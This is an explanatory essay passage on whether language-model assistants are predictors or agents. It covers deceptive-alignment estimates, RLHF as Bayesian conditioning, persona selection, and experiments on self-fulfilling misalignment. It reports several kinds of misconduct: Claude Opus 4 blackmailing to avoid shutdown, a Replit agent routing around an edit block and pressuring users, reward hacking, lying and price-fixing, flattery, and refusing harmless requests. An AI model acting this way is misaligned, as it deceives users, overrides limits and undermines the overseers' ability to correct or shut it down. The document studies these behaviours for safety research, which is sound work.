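Better tests would have to examine the model's internals. Hubinger and colleagues want tools that can detect the precursors of deception, such as self-knowledge and long-term goals, before a model can hide them. Such tools could also check whether a model has a fixed camera. The most powerful tools would let researchers edit the model's beliefs about the world, so they could directly remove other AIs from its picture of the world instead of adding observations that only suggest there are none. Building these would require solving most of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

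### How likely a scheming predictor is

Estimates of the danger from prediction training alone are mostly low. Wheaton puts the chance of deceptive alignment at under 1% by default. In the online debate about the simplicity argument, Hubinger first gave about 1% for pretraining or light further training, then raised it to about 5% and cited a talk in which he had said 5% to 10%. When the other researcher pointed out that Hubinger had once given 30% for deceptive language models, Hubinger replied that this figure included cases where developers did substantially more training after pretraining.

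In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Hubinger lowered his estimate for pretraining from 5–10% to 1–5%. He wrote that prediction training had continued to produce predictors instead of agents "even through substantial scaling", but left some chance that this would change.

By Bayes' rule, lowering the estimate from 10% to 5% because no deceptive base model has appeared makes sense if such a model would have been detected about half the time. Lowering it from 5% to 1% requires a detection chance of about 80%. Those detection chances are reasonable for models too weak to hide a goal, but a model that could hide one would look exactly like a good predictor. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, cautions that researchers have been working "on easy mode" because their models aren't really superhuman.

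Misbehaviour in current AIs doesn't settle whether goal-directed search would arise inside a predictor. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes the faults of today's assistants mainly to poorly designed reward training and doesn't interpret them as signs of coherent misaligned goals.

The researcher who challenged Hubinger put the probability at perhaps 5%, assuming that pretraining alone, without reward training or long written reasoning, produces an AI able to replace all human experts. Such a model would have to do much of its thinking internally, where nobody could read it. Conditioning needs a predictor that can do difficult research, and that predictor would be more like this model than like the base models that have looked safe so far.

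## Assistants as predicted AI characters

Few people use a base model directly, without the further training, largely with rewards, that turns it into an assistant. Hubinger's estimate of 1–5% for deception arising in pretraining doesn't cover this further training. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues asked whether this training leaves the predictor intact and only changes what its predictions are conditioned on.

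They called this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people repeatedly choose the better of two answers, a second model learns to score answers as those people would, and developers train the language model to earn high scores.

If the hypothesis is true, a reward conditions the model as a prompt does. It can also impose conditions that a prompt can't, because a prompt has to contain particular words, while a reward can favour any text that meets a description. Developers could then use rewards to impose a condition they think is safe. If the hypothesis is false, the trained model may be an agent that picks its answers to get a high reward, and changing the condition wouldn't stop it from doing so. Hubinger and colleagues considered the hypothesis plausible but uncertain.

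### Reward as evidence

If developers trained a language model only to maximize its reward, the optimal model would write the single highest-scoring text every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse. It would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

Developers prevent it by adding a penalty for moving away from the base model. Let π0(x) be the probability the base model gives to a text x, π(x) the trained model's probability, and r(x) the reward. Training then maximizes:

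average of r(x) − β × average of ln(π(x) / π0(x))

Both averages run over the texts the trained model writes. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. The number β sets how much reward it takes to justify moving away. Korbak and colleagues show that the best possible model under this goal is:

π*(x) ∝ π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

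The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible continuations. The base model gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1. The first has a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1. The table shows the value of the training goal for several trained models.

| Probability of the second continuation | Average reward | KL divergence | Goal with β = 1 | Goal with β = 0.1 |
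|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 23% | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.01 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.30 | −1.30 | 0.77 |

With β = 1, the formula multiplies the second continuation's 0.1 by e, which gives 0.272, and leaves the first at 0.9. The second then gets 0.272/1.172, or about 23%. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the 0.1 by about 22,000, and the second continuation gets over 99.9%.

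This is Bayes' rule again, with the base model's probabilities as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. The reward is weak evidence when β is large and almost conclusive when β is near zero. Hubinger and colleagues suggest making the correspondence exact by using the logarithm of a probability as the reward. If a person thinks the first continuation has a 20% chance of being helpful and the second 80%, the rewards are ln 0.2 and ln 0.8. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the base probabilities by 0.2 and 0.8. The second continuation then gets 31%, the probability a good predictor would give it when conditioned on the continuation being helpful.

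### Where practice departs from the formula

The formula describes the result of perfect training, which a real network may be unable to represent. Developers also often leave out the explicit penalty and stop training when the model has moved a certain distance. Hubinger and colleagues don't think the proof covers this shortcut, but they were reassured by an experiment by Gao and colleagues. In that experiment, an explicit penalty let models earn more of the training reward for the same distance moved, but didn't improve the quality that the reward was supposed to measure.

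Under the formula, two texts with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the base model. Finished assistants visibly depart from this, because a model that finds one well-rewarded kind of answer tends to stick to it, which researchers call mode collapse. A model trained to avoid harm may, for example, refuse harmless requests. Hubinger and colleagues attribute this to the fact that pretraining penalizes a model for giving a low probability to anything people write, while reward training penalizes it for writing anything people would dislike. They think mode collapse may even be useful for safety, because a model that is supposed to predict humans shouldn't often write things no human would.

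The evidence is also noisy. Korbak and colleagues report that in two well-known studies, the people comparing answers agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time. The language model then trains against a second model that imitates those judgments, and it can find texts that the second model scores too highly. Korbak and colleagues call their account preliminary and say it doesn't explain some regularities in RLHF experiments, such as how average reward grows as the model moves away from its starting point.

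More importantly, the formula specifies the probabilities of texts but not how a network computes them. Two networks could give the same answers in training, one by predicting what a helpful speaker would say and the other by working out what earns reward.

Hubinger and colleagues think that both routes to deception described earlier could produce the second kind. If the order of learning matters, the model starts by predicting a helpful agent in full, and gradient descent gradually removes everything except the agent's own problem-solving, because the reward no longer requires the model to predict anything else. If training finds the simplest model that scores well, reward training makes an honest predictor more complicated, because the model has to store in its parameters the condition that a prompt would otherwise supply. They suggest mixing ordinary prediction training into the reward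 training, so that the model has to remain a general predictor. This should help most in the first case, where it matters that training began with a predictor.

### One reward, many characters

Even if training only imposes a condition, developers don't know which one. Rewarding helpfulness could impose "This is a very helpful AI", "This is an AI pretending to be helpful" or "The following text is helpful", since all three would earn a high reward. Similarly, if developers reward images that people find beautiful, the model might learn to predict a more beautiful world, one rater's taste, or a flatterer who wants that rater's approval.

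Suppose that at the start of a conversation the base model gives a 10% probability to the speaker being a helpful AI, 1% to an AI that pretends to be helpful, and 89% to speakers who would give the rewarded answers one time in a thousand. After training on those answers, the formula gives probabilities of about 90%, 9% and 1%. Training has nearly eliminated the other speakers, but the helpful AI is still ten times as likely as the pretender, because both gave the same answers.

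Only situations in which the two characters would behave differently can change that ratio, and an AI that is pretending will try to behave well whenever it might be in training. So the ratio depends on what the model learned in pretraining about how often AIs pretend.

### Telling a model that it is an AI

For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues advised against training a model to act as an AI, since it would then predict what an AI would do. Companies routinely do this by formatting conversations as dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and training the model to write the Assistant's lines. According to Marks and colleagues, one of the first things the model learns in this training is that the Assistant is an AI.

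According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, post-training selects and refines one of the many characters a base model can simulate, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. Where post-training doesn't determine how the Assistant should behave, the language model draws on depictions of AIs in its pretraining data, including HAL 9000 and the Terminator.

This hazard can arise even when the user's request is ordinary, because the developers have already specified that the speaker is an AI. With exceptional research, the hazard came from an improbable request that made a malign author likely.

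Several experiments fit the idea that fine-tuning selects a character. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests, and in unrelated conversations it began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. This makes sense if the model infers what sort of character would secretly write insecure code. When the requests openly asked for insecure code, training on the same answers did not have this effect, because the answers no longer suggested bad intentions. In another experiment, training on archaic bird names led a model to say that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late 1870s.

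A model can learn to play a character from statements about it as well as from examples of its behaviour. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had not been trained on any examples of Pangolin's answers.

Research on models' internals also supports this view. Wang and colleagues looked for patterns of activity in GPT-4o that grew stronger when narrow training made it broadly misaligned. The pattern that most strongly controlled this change was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. At least in this case, fine-tuning seems to have strengthened something the model had already learned from its earlier training on text.

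### Testing the effect of writing about AI

If a model predicts its own character from text about AIs, warnings about dangerous AI could help make the model dangerous. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made this argument prominent in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025). He argued that a model trained to predict posts about AIs having bad goals is more likely to adopt bad goals, and he asked laboratories to test this and break the cycle if it was real.

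This self-fulfilling prophecy differs from the bank run because it doesn't depend on people reacting to a forecast. People who write about future AI make the forecast, and the model trained on their text fulfils it.

Cameron Tice and colleagues ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*, the study of base models already mentioned. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. Each took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100, a chip widely used for AI. The models differed only in what they read about AI:

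- One read ordinary web text with nothing removed.
- One read the same text after a word filter had removed most discussion of AI, along with hostile non-human characters. The filter flagged 9.3% of the main training data.
- One read the unfiltered text plus invented documents in which AIs behave badly, making up about 1% of the total.
- One read the unfiltered text plus a similar quantity of invented documents in which AIs face the same temptations and behave well.

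Tice and colleagues measured misalignment with 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering a good and a bad action. The bad action would help an AI pursue almost any goal, for example by letting it avoid being shut down. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make the successor share the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from blog posts, podcasts and textbook chapters on AI safety. The researchers asked each question in eight formats, with the answers in both orders, so a model that guessed would choose the bad action half the time.

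The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect carried over to new situations.

| What the model read about AI | Bad action chosen, questions with matching documents | Bad action chosen, textbook questions |
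|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than filtering. No training documents matched the textbook questions, so memorized answers can't explain the fall from 40% to 6%. But the textbook and the articles cover similar dangers, so the questions are still close to the training documents.

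The evidence that writing about bad AIs does harm is weaker. Removing discussion of AI clearly helped, but the filter also removed neutral discussion, so the experiment doesn't show which part mattered. Adding bad examples raised the rate by only six points on one set of questions, to 51%, which is about what guessing would give. It didn't raise the rate at all on the other set.

The models had only been pretrained at this stage, so their answers are predictions of how an AI assistant would act, not evidence that the models have aims of their own. The experiment is therefore a good test of conditioning, and it supports the claim that the condition "this is an AI" gets its meaning from the training text.

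### What survives further training

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same assistant training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. After this training, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read ordinary text chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had read about well-behaved AIs. The model that had read extra documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the ordinary-text model but worse than the one that had read good examples. One explanation is that a model that clearly recognizes bad behaviour is easier to train out of it.

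The good documents also worked when they were added late in training. Models trained on them only in the last 1% of base training chose the bad action 15.2% of the time after assistant training, compared with 13.2% for models trained on them throughout. Developers could therefore apply the method to a base model they already have. The method lowered scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points on average.

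The effects of assistant training were less durable than those of pretraining. A forum post about *Alignment Pretraining* reports that after further fine-tuning on harmless material, the models drifted back towards the misalignment rates they had shown before assistant training. This drift was an improvement for the models that had read only good examples.

The study tested only small models, and answering a question with two options is much easier than behaving well through a long task with tools. Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition because repeating the runs would have cost too much, and they left out the heavy reinforcement learning that leading companies now use. Training on text about good AIs also did not protect the models against misbehaving broadly after narrow bad training, such as training on insecure code.

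Filtering can also have a drawback. A commenter on the forum post about *Alignment Pretraining* considered removing all text about reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. A model trained without that text might cheat less often at first. But if it found a cheat by chance and training rewarded it, the model would have less information about what it was doing and might become more broadly misaligned.

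### The case against worrying

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, often hears that such stories might cause what they describe. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, which the group published in 2025 before Tice and colleagues' results, argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on a finished model's values. Claude behaves much as Anthropic trained it to, not like the Terminator, and it shares the company's interest in animal welfare, which most internet text doesn't reflect. When Claude does misbehave, for example by flattering users, it is usually because training rewarded that behavior.

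AI Futures Project expects the influence of pretraining to shrink further as companies use more computing power for reinforcement learning on math and programming problems. The group thinks this will make models care about succeeding and treat rules as obstacles. It cites a programming agent at Replit that was told not to edit a certain file. The agent wrote a separate program to get around the block, then tried to persuade users to make the change.

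The group's main experimental evidence comes from Anthropic. Hu and colleagues trained Claude on invented documents describing it as a habitual reward hacker and, in a comparison run, on documents saying it never reward hacks. The first version cheated more on a hard task. Every kind of later training aimed at the model's behaviour sharply reduced the cheating, although a slight increase remained in one condition, which the group admits is unexplained. The invented documents also came in a separate round of fine-tuning, which made them far more prominent than a few stories scattered through pretraining would be.

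The group also gives practical reasons to keep writing: one more story changes almost nothing, and if stories do turn out to matter, companies can filter them or add better ones. An essay of 10,000 tokens would be one part in 55 million of the text that Tice and colleagues used. This is a strong reply to the complaint about any one author, but a weaker one to the general hypothesis, which concerns all writing about AI taken together.

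The two sides hardly disagree about whether people should stop writing. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project commented on Alex Turner's (TurnTrout's) post that he agreed with its claims, but wanted it to say clearly that the solution is to change how companies train AIs, not what people discuss. Turner added a note saying so.

One reader of the AI Futures article thought it dismissed a more specific danger, that later training may control a model's behaviour in familiar situations while in unfamiliar ones the model falls back on characters it learned in pretraining. The reader pointed to chatbots that encouraged users' delusions, much like manipulative flatterers in literature. This explanation is hard to test, since the flattery could equally come from training that rewarded pleasing the user. It matters for conditioning because a user who asks about a hypothetical world is deliberately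 putting the model in an unfamiliar situation.

Filtering out stories about AI might also miss much of the relevant text, because a model can learn about self-preservation from text about people and then attribute it to an AI. A commenter on Turner's post looked at an analysis of which training passages most influenced a model's statement that it would prefer to keep running. The top passage was a script involving HAL, and the next was about an exhausted man facing a snake and expecting to die.

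### Results from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI tried the method on a larger model in March 2026. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes three versions of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. OpenAI trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, another on as many about badly behaved ones, and the third on neither. It then gave all three the same training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, but left out its usual safety training to isolate the effect of the documents.

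On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three versions came out in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than with the smaller models, and all three chose good actions much more often. OpenAI says that such effects tended to disappear with reasoning training. In more realistic conversations, the version trained on extra documents about good AIs and the one trained on extra documents about bad AIs scored about the same on most tests, and no worse than the version trained on neither. On one test, the version trained on documents about bad AIs behaved best. The three versions had similar average scores in tests as agents, such as attempting programming tasks that can't be solved without cheating.

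OpenAI suggests that training a model on documents about either kind of AI makes the topic of misbehaviour more prominent, so later training can correct it more efficiently. This is consistent with Tice and colleagues' finding that bad examples didn't result in a worse assistant. OpenAI also warns that its 340 million tokens of documents may have been too few, and that such documents might make a model better at recognising tests instead of better behaved.

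Anthropic has reported more favourable results. The Next Web (2026) reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has resorted to blackmail in a test scenario where Claude Opus 4 had done so in 2025 to avoid being shut down. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) reports that the company now attributes Opus 4's behaviour mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself.

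A model that scores zero on one test of misbehaviour may still misbehave in other situations, as Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* acknowledges. When Anthropic trained a model on situations very similar to the test, it blackmailed less often but did no better on a separate assessment it hadn't been trained for. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero on the test after such training, but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character Anthropic wants it to have, and on stories about admirable AIs improved behaviour even in situations unlike those in the documents or stories. Anthropic also found that examples of good behaviour often weren't enough without explanations of why it was good.

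The two companies' results don't directly conflict, since Anthropic used different documents and also gave its models safety training. Anthropic's success is what one would expect if stories help define the Assistant's character. But showing that good stories improve a model doesn't show that bad stories caused its faults. Turner himself described self-fulfilling misalignment as still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

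### Whether the assistants of 2026 are still predictors

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains, and they describe a range of views. At one end, the "operating system" view is that the language model only runs a simulation and any goals belong to the characters in it. At the other, the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster from horror fiction, is that the model has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask.

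On the "router" view, which falls between these, training adds a simple mechanism for choosing characters. Suppose a model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies. It could instead learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, and Bob would honestly say that he doesn't know. No character lies in the second case, but the system still deceives the user, and studying the characters one at a time wouldn't reveal the deception.

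Some evidence supports the operating system view. Tools that break a model's internal activity into recognizable concepts usually work on both the base model and the assistant made from it, so further training seems to leave most of those concepts in place. Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' activity that tracks how strongly a model is playing the Assistant. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. Outside a conversation, assistants often go back to predicting text. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, it continued the request as if it were part of a computer file.

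Other evidence shows that further training does more than condition the base model. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to flip a coin and send a probability puzzle if it lands heads, or a request to help poison a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message stops just before the result. Claude continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants with different tasks, it consistently favoured the side assigned to the pleasant task, whether that was heads or tails. The base model gave each side a probability of about 50%.

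The outcome of a coin flip doesn't depend on which task the Assistant would like, so the base model's forecast was right and the assistant's was wrong. The user was speaking at that point, so the Assistant's preferences had affected a prediction about someone else. Marks and colleagues point out that this need not mean the model has goals of its own, since the Assistant's traits might leak into everything the model writes. Either way, it is a problem when using an assistant for conditioning, because a model whose forecasts lean towards what its character would like may also lean that way when asked which alignment method succeeded.

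Marks and colleagues also note that assistants contain some internal features that their base models lack, although in one study these made up less than 1% of features. They conclude that it is too strong to say fine-tuning is only conditioning. Evidence is mixed on whether further training teaches new skills. One study found that language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining text, while another found that small models learned to solve hard chess puzzles that they apparently couldn't solve before.

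Misbehaviour also doesn't settle whether an assistant is predicting a character. Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximize profits in a simulated business, fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. The model may have been predicting a ruthless business owner, a common character in its training text, or it may have acquired a general drive to succeed, as the AI Futures Project expects. Either would lead to the same lies, so telling them apart would take situations in which they lead to different behaviour.

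The main reason to expect assistants to become less like characters is the growth of reinforcement learning. The AI Futures Project cited an analysis suggesting that reasoning training would grow from between 1% and 10% of the computing power used in training to half of it by 2026. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed play without human text, since programs starting from random parameters have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. Marks and colleagues say that longer and more intensive training might make assistants less like characters. They had not noticed the persona selection model becoming less accurate during 2025, when this training grew substantially, but they describe this only as an impression.

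They think the change would be more likely if companies trained models for work that no character in the training text has done, such as reading industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories at once. However, each generation of assistants adds to the text that the next one learns from. A base model from 2020 predicted an AI assistant mostly from fiction and from simple programs such as Alexa. A base model from 2026 has been trained on many real conversations with assistants, so the character it predicts may be much closer to the assistants that companies have already released, including their faults.
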